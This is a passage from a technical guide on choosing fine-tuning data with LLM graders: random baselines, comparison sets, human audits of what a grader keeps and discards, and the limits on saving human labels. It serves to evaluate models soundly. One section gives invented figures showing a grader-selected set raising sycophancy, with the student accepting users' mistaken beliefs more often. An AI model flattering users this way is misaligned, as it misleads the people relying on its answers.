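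Scores for whole datasets have the same weakness. Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DataPrep-Bench*, compared 18 measures, including DEITA's quality scorer, with the results of training three models on 8 to 14 datasets in each of six fields. The existing quality and diversity measures either worked only in narrow areas or changed direction, so that a high score predicted better results in one setting and worse results in another. Their own measure, which compares a dataset with a trusted one from the same field, was the only one whose correlation with the results exceeded 0.70 in mathematics, science and medicine. No measure was reliable in finance or law.

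### Random choice in large pools

Researchers have often demonstrated selection methods on small pools of data from a single source. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) retested six of these methods on two much larger pools, OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and the English part of WildChat, which has over 440,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. The team used each method to choose 10,000 examples and also drew five random sets of the same size. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on every set and averaged the results over tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions.

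| Student and pool | Five random sets | Six selection methods | Selection by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, OpenHermes | 57.0–59.3 | 54.0–59.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2, WildChat | 58.5–59.6 | 53.8–60.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3, OpenHermes | 51.6–54.0 | 47.6–53.5 | 56.2 |
| Llama 3, WildChat | 52.8–54.4 | 51.2–54.6 | 55.5 |

Of the 24 results in the middle column, five beat the best random set and ten were worse than the worst random set. If the methods were equivalent to random choice, we would expect about four of each. The methods therefore beat the best random set about as often as chance would predict, but did worse than the worst one much more often. Xia and colleagues' own significance tests found no advantage for any method.

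The last column shows a simpler rule that groups examples by meaning and selects by length within each group. It beat every random set for Llama 3 but not for Qwen2, so length is a useful baseline for some student models but isn't dependable for all of them.

All six methods rely on signals such as the student's own loss or the variety of the data. Xia and colleagues left out external graders, including those behind AlpaGasus and DEITA, because grading pools this large would have cost too much. Their results give reason for caution about small demonstrations, but they don't show that a strong grader would fail on a large pool.

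Two later studies are more favorable to selection. In one, *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), random choice outperformed all but two of the methods tested. The best method, RDS+, picks examples whose internal representations in a model are similar to those of samples from the target tasks. It beat a balanced random selection at every size. With 326,000 examples, about 6% of the pool, it scored 50.8, against 50.9 for training on the whole pool. However, the gains justified the extra computing only for selections of roughly that size or larger.

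Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, suggest that random choice does so well because it preserves the mix of the pool. They tested five scores that favour difficult examples on three sets of multiple-choice questions, and random choice often did as well or better. To measure coverage, they sorted each pool into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the selected data with its share of the pool. The student's accuracy was higher when the shares matched more closely, and the correlations had magnitudes between 0.71 and 0.90. Part of this relationship must come from size, because the selections ranged from 1% to 75% of the data, and a larger selection both resembles the pool more closely and trains a better model.

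In a second, more direct experiment, Pandia and colleagues took one example from each of many clusters in a 50,000-example sample of Tulu 3. Trained on 5% of the data chosen this way, OLMo 2 7B scored 62.6% on MMLU, compared with 61.2% for random choice and 62.2% for the full sample. On HumanEval, random choice scored higher at that size, 36.5% to 31.8%, and the coverage method led only with larger selections. Coverage seems worth protecting, but it isn't a complete method either.

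### When graded selection helps

The evidence for graded selection is strongest when the pool is noisy. DEITA's quality scorer improved on random choice by about twice as much in its weaker pool as in its stronger one. In Shen's comparisons, selecting by ChatGPT's scores beat random choice at both sizes on Alpaca, whose answers came from an older model. On Dolly, which people wrote, it did slightly worse than random choice at the smaller size.

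A small selected set saves training time, but the grader's advantage over random choice isn't necessarily greatest when the selection is small. Shen found a larger advantage for the bigger selection on both Alpaca and Dolly, and RDS+ was worth the compute only at large sizes.

The closest evidence for external graders on large pools is Pang and colleagues' work on correcting scores, in which selection by score alone beat random choice by only about 1 point. A gain so small is worth having if the grading is cheap, but a developer should confirm it on the actual pool and student model.

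### Choosing the comparison sets

Suppose a developer keeps the 2,000 highest-scoring conversations from a pool of 10,000. The assistant's side averages 450 tokens in the selected conversations and 300 in the pool as a whole. A fair test needs at least three comparison sets:

| Training set | Conversations | Assistant's tokens | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the grader | 2,000 | 900,000 | |
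| Random, equal size | 2,000 | 600,000 | Whether any 2,000 conversations would do |
| Random, equal length | 3,000 | 900,000 | Whether the gain comes from having more text |
| Longest replies | 2,000 | Over 900,000 | Whether sorting by length would do as well |

The length should count only the assistant's tokens if the loss does, and Necula and colleagues' results illustrate why. Neither random set is a perfect comparison, because one has less text than the selected set and the other has more conversations. If the selected set beats both, extra length is unlikely to be the explanation. If it loses to the longest replies, the developer could have selected by word count instead of using a grader.

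The selected set may also have a different mix of topics from the random one. To separate the effect of the mix from the effect of the scores, the developer can draw another random set with the same share of each topic as the selected set. If that set does just as well, the benefit came from the mix, and a quota for each topic would have been enough.

A developer who compares the selected set with only one random set could mistake luck for a gain. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, the best and worst of the five random sets from OpenHermes differed by more than 2 points for each student. Three to five random sets are better, and the developer should also train on the selected set more than once, since training varies from run to run.

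When the filter keeps most of the pool, the test becomes less sensitive. In the worked example, the kept set is 82% good and a random set would be about 60% good, so the two students may differ only slightly. A more sensitive test is to train one student on 2,000 kept conversations and another on 2,000 discarded ones, of which only about 18% are good. If they perform equally well, the scores contain little that matters for training, at least with this student and these tests.

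### Comparing the students

Neither the grader that chose the data nor a close relative of the generator should judge the final comparison, because preference leakage could favour one of the students. Where possible, the developer should use tests with checkable answers, then have people compare the students' responses to open-ended prompts without knowing which student wrote them. A model unrelated to the original grader or the generator is a cheaper substitute for people if it agrees with them on a sample.

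Small tests can be misleading. If people prefer the student trained on the selected data in 165 of 300 comparisons, its win rate is 55%, give or take 5.6 points, so the two students could still be equally good. With the same win rate over 1,200 comparisons, the margin would be 2.8 points and the preference would be clear. Reporting the average length of each student's answers also helps, because people and graders can both reward detail.

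The test should also include a student model trained without the new data. Liang and colleagues compared models trained on Dolly alone with models trained on Dolly plus synthetic data from one of 12 generators. For Llama 3.1 8B, all 12 synthetic sets lowered average scores in mathematics and science and raised them in finance. A selected set could therefore beat a random one only because it does less harm, and still be worse than no new data.

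Average performance can also improve while a particular fault gets worse. The previous section described experiments in which sycophancy rose while other faults fell. Each student should therefore answer the same prompts for unwanted behaviour before and after training, including cases where the user is wrong, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and questions with no known answer. Here are some invented results for 400 prompts in which the user states a mistaken belief:

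| Student | Replies that accept the mistake | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48 | 12% |
| After training on the random set | 60 | 15% |
| After training on the selected set | 88 | 22% |

The 3-point rise after training on the random set is within the margin of error. The rise after training on the selected set was 7 points larger, which is more than chance would usually produce, since the margin on that difference is about 5 points. This suggests that the grader is favouring agreeable replies. Without the random set, the developer would have seen only a rise from 12% to 22% and could not have told whether the pool or the selection had caused it.

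### Reading what the grader kept and discarded

Training comparisons show whether selection helped, but people have to read some of the conversations to find out which mistakes the grader made. In the worked example, the grader kept 6,600 of the 10,000 conversations and discarded 3,400. The developer draws 200 at random from each group, mixes them, and gives them to readers with the rubric but without the grader's decisions.

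The test should use conversations that the developer did not use to choose the grader or set the cutoff. The developer chose the grader because it did best on those conversations, so its results on them are likely to be too favourable.

If the readers judge 164 of the 200 kept conversations good, the estimated precision is 82%. The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200) = 0.053

The true figure is therefore probably between 77% and 87%. Reading 800 kept conversations instead would halve the margin, at four times the cost.

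Suppose the readers also judge 35 of the 200 discarded conversations good, or 17.5%. At that rate, the filter threw away about 600 good conversations among the 3,400 it discarded, with a range of roughly 420 to 770. The kept set has about 5,400 good ones, so recall is about 90%. A developer who read only the kept sample could not have estimated recall.

The developer can learn more by sorting the same 400 conversations by topic. Each kept conversation in the sample represents 33 in the pool and each discarded one represents 17, so the developer has to weight the counts by those numbers before combining them.

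| Topic | Good in kept sample | Good in discarded sample | Estimated share of good conversations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and mathematics | 95 of 110 | 4 of 40 | 2% |
| Factual questions | 46 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 9% |
| Personal advice | 23 of 30 | 22 of 100 | 33% |
| All | 164 of 200 | 35 of 200 | 10% |

For advice, the sample represents 23 × 33 = 759 good conversations kept and 22 × 17 = 374 rejected, so the filter lost a third of the good ones. Advice also fell from about 27% of the pool to 15% of the kept set. Some of that drop is justified because much of the advice was bad, but the grader also seems too harsh on good advice. The developer could lower the cutoff for that topic or have people restore some of the rejected conversations.

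The topic figures are rough because they come from small groups. Checking the overall mix doesn't require human readers. A researcher can cluster the full pool, as Pandia and colleagues did, and compare each cluster's share before and after selection to find topics that have nearly disappeared. People can then read discarded conversations from those clusters to judge whether the loss matters.

The audit can also help with the next batch. It implies that the grader passes about 90% of good conversations and 30% of bad ones, which gives a simple correction:

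share of good conversations = (pass rate − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30)

At the original pass rate of 66%, this gives 60%, as it should. If the grader passes 54% of a new batch, the estimate is 40% good, which suggests the generator has got worse. The correction fails if the new batch contains different faults, because the grader's error rates will have changed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a fuller method that builds both error rates into the estimate and can allow for a grader that is more reliable on some kinds of output than on others.

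### How many human labels a grader can save

Since human labels are expensive, a developer may hope to have a grader evaluate thousands of answers and use only a few human labels to correct its bias. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that when the grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even the best correction can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

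A common correction shows where the limit comes from. People label a random sample, and the grader labels both that sample and a much larger set:

estimate = human average on the sample + c × (grader's average on the large set − grader's average on the sample)

If the sample happens to contain unusually good answers, the grader's average on it will probably be high too, and the second term lowers the estimate. The developer chooses c to minimise the error. With a very large set of grader labels, the number of human labels needed for a given margin of error is:

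labels needed with the grader = (1 − r²) × labels needed without it

Here r is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels. To halve the human work, r² has to reach 0.5.

In the simplest case, a student answers 80% of a set of true-or-false questions correctly. The grader answers the same questions and marks the student wrong whenever their answers differ. Exactly one of them is right each time they differ, so if the grader is no more accurate than the student overall, it is right in at most half of their disagreements.

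At best, then, the grader catches all of the student's mistakes, which are 20% of the questions, but also marks as wrong another 20% that the student got right. This gives an r² of 0.375, so a developer who would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs 625. If the student is right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 526. The reduction in labels approaches half as the student improves but never reaches it.

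Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in their experiments were even smaller than the theoretical limit. The theorem doesn't restrict a grader that is more accurate than the student, which is common when a small student trains on data that a large model selected. The limit matters most when the student is as strong as the best available grader, or when a model grades its own answers. In those cases, a developer who would need 400 human labels for a reliable estimate without the grader should still plan to pay for at least 200, however many conversations the grader can score.
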